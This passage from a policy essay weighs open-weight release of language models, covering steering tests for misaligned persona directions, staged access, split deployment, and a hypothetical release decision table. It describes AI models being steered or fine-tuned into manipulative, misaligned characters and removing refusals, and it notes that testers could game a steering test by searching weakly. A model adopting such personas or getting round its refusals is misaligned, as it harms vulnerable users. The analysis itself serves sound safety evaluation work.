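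Fine-tuning tests can't fully replace steering tests. Casper and colleagues point out that safety measures that withstand some kinds of tampering can fail against others. Steering tests would also need very little computing compared with training, even for a model the size of Inkling.

The main objection to testing for these directions before release is that the result is predictable. If every model has a direction that brings out a misaligned character, a rule against releasing steerable models would forbid every release, and running the test without acting on the result would waste money. Supporters of testing therefore need a threshold between these extremes. They could compare the new model with existing open models, searching equally long for directions in each. They could also measure how the steered model affects people or what it does with tools, instead of how evil it sounds. No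 published release standard seems to include such a threshold yet.

### Hosted and staged access

A developer can also choose an option between chat-only access and full release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access, from completely private to completely open, with hosted fine-tuning in the middle. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers for open-weight release instead of a choice between open and closed. Thinking Machines suggests that before deciding whether to publish the weights, developers give security teams early access, let approved groups fine-tune the model, and give approved researchers access to its internals. The company sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service, so it has a commercial interest in these middle stages as well as a safety argument for them.

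While a provider keeps the weights private, it can protect against malicious personas by declining to offer villain directions, watching for customers who are building manipulative companions, and closing their accounts. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights, as Z.ai acknowledged about GLM-5.3. Delaying publication by two weeks can still help against hacking, because defenders can repair their software before attackers get the model. Lonely people have no comparable fix for manipulative companions, so a short delay does little against malicious personas except allow more time for testing.

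One way to give users part of a model is split deployment, in which some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the provider's. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and that exchanging data at every step of an answer slows the model down. Split deployment also seems poorly suited to preventing steering, since users could add a vector to the activations in the layers they hold. Encrypting the whole model might prevent this, but current methods are practical for only tens of millions of parameters, which is far too few.

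Research would suffer if developers stopped publishing weights. Most of the steering experiments on misaligned personas, for example, used open models. Thinking Machines says open weights let researchers discover how shallow refusals are. Giving approved researchers access to a model's internals would preserve some of this work, but the developer would decide whom to approve and might be reluctant to approve its critics.

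Competition would suffer too. Companies that build on a hosted model depend on the provider's prices and rules, and a hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers may not be able to use one. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping. A developer that waits also risks losing customers to a rival that releases its weights immediately.

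### A hypothetical release

Suppose a company wants to publish a 30-billion-parameter model and gets these invented test results. With its refusals trained away, the model is no better at biology or hacking than existing open models and stays below the company's danger threshold. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes 50% of its answers to open-ended questions misaligned. Steering with the best of 30 persona directions makes 55% misaligned, compared with 50% for a similar open model in which the company searched equally hard for a direction. Each percentage comes from 240 answers.

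All three positions support release here. The model has no new dangerous skill, and steering adds little beyond fine-tuning. The five-point gap between the two steered models is also weak evidence that the new one is worse, because chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time if the models were equal. Someone who favors steering tests would still want the result in the model card.

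Changing one result at a time shows where the positions part:

| Changed result | Judge capability alone | Steering changes nothing | Test steered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without refusals, the model gives novices real help with a biological weapon | Withhold | Withhold, because the usual tests still apply | Withhold |
| Steering and fine-tuning both give 85% | Release | Release | Delay and test the steered model's conduct |
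| Steering gives 85% and fine-tuning still gives 50% | Release | Reconsider, because steering now adds something | Delay and test the steered model's conduct |
| In a trial, the steered model manipulates people far better than existing open models do | Withhold if manipulation counts as a dangerous capability | Reconsider, because the usual tests missed this | Withhold |
| Steering gives 2% | Release | Release | Release if other testers can't raise the rate |

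The rise in villainous answers from 55% to 85% should probably not decide whether to release a model's weights, even though it looks alarming. An operator who wants a villain can throw away the harmless answers and ask again. At 55%, each villainous answer takes 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 attempts on average, and at 85% it takes 1/0.85 ≈ 1.2. The higher rate saves the operator some computing but doesn't make the villain more convincing.

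The 2% result deserves suspicion because the testers may simply have chosen a poor direction. A company that wanted to publish the weights could also get a low rate by not searching very hard, which is a reason to let outsiders run the test.

The trial with people gives the strongest reason to withhold the weights, because it measures a harm that the new model would add. It is also the hardest evidence to get. Kirk and colleagues needed thousands of participants to measure differences of a few points, and a company can't ethically expose vulnerable people to a model that it has made as manipulative as possible. The company would probably have to test a milder character on healthy adults and use the results to estimate how the more manipulative one would affect vulnerable people.

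If the trial went badly, the company could host the model and give approved researchers access to its internals. It could reconsider once other developers had published models equally good at manipulation, which might take only months. By then, releasing its own weights would add less risk, but the public would face more total risk than when the company first decided to wait.
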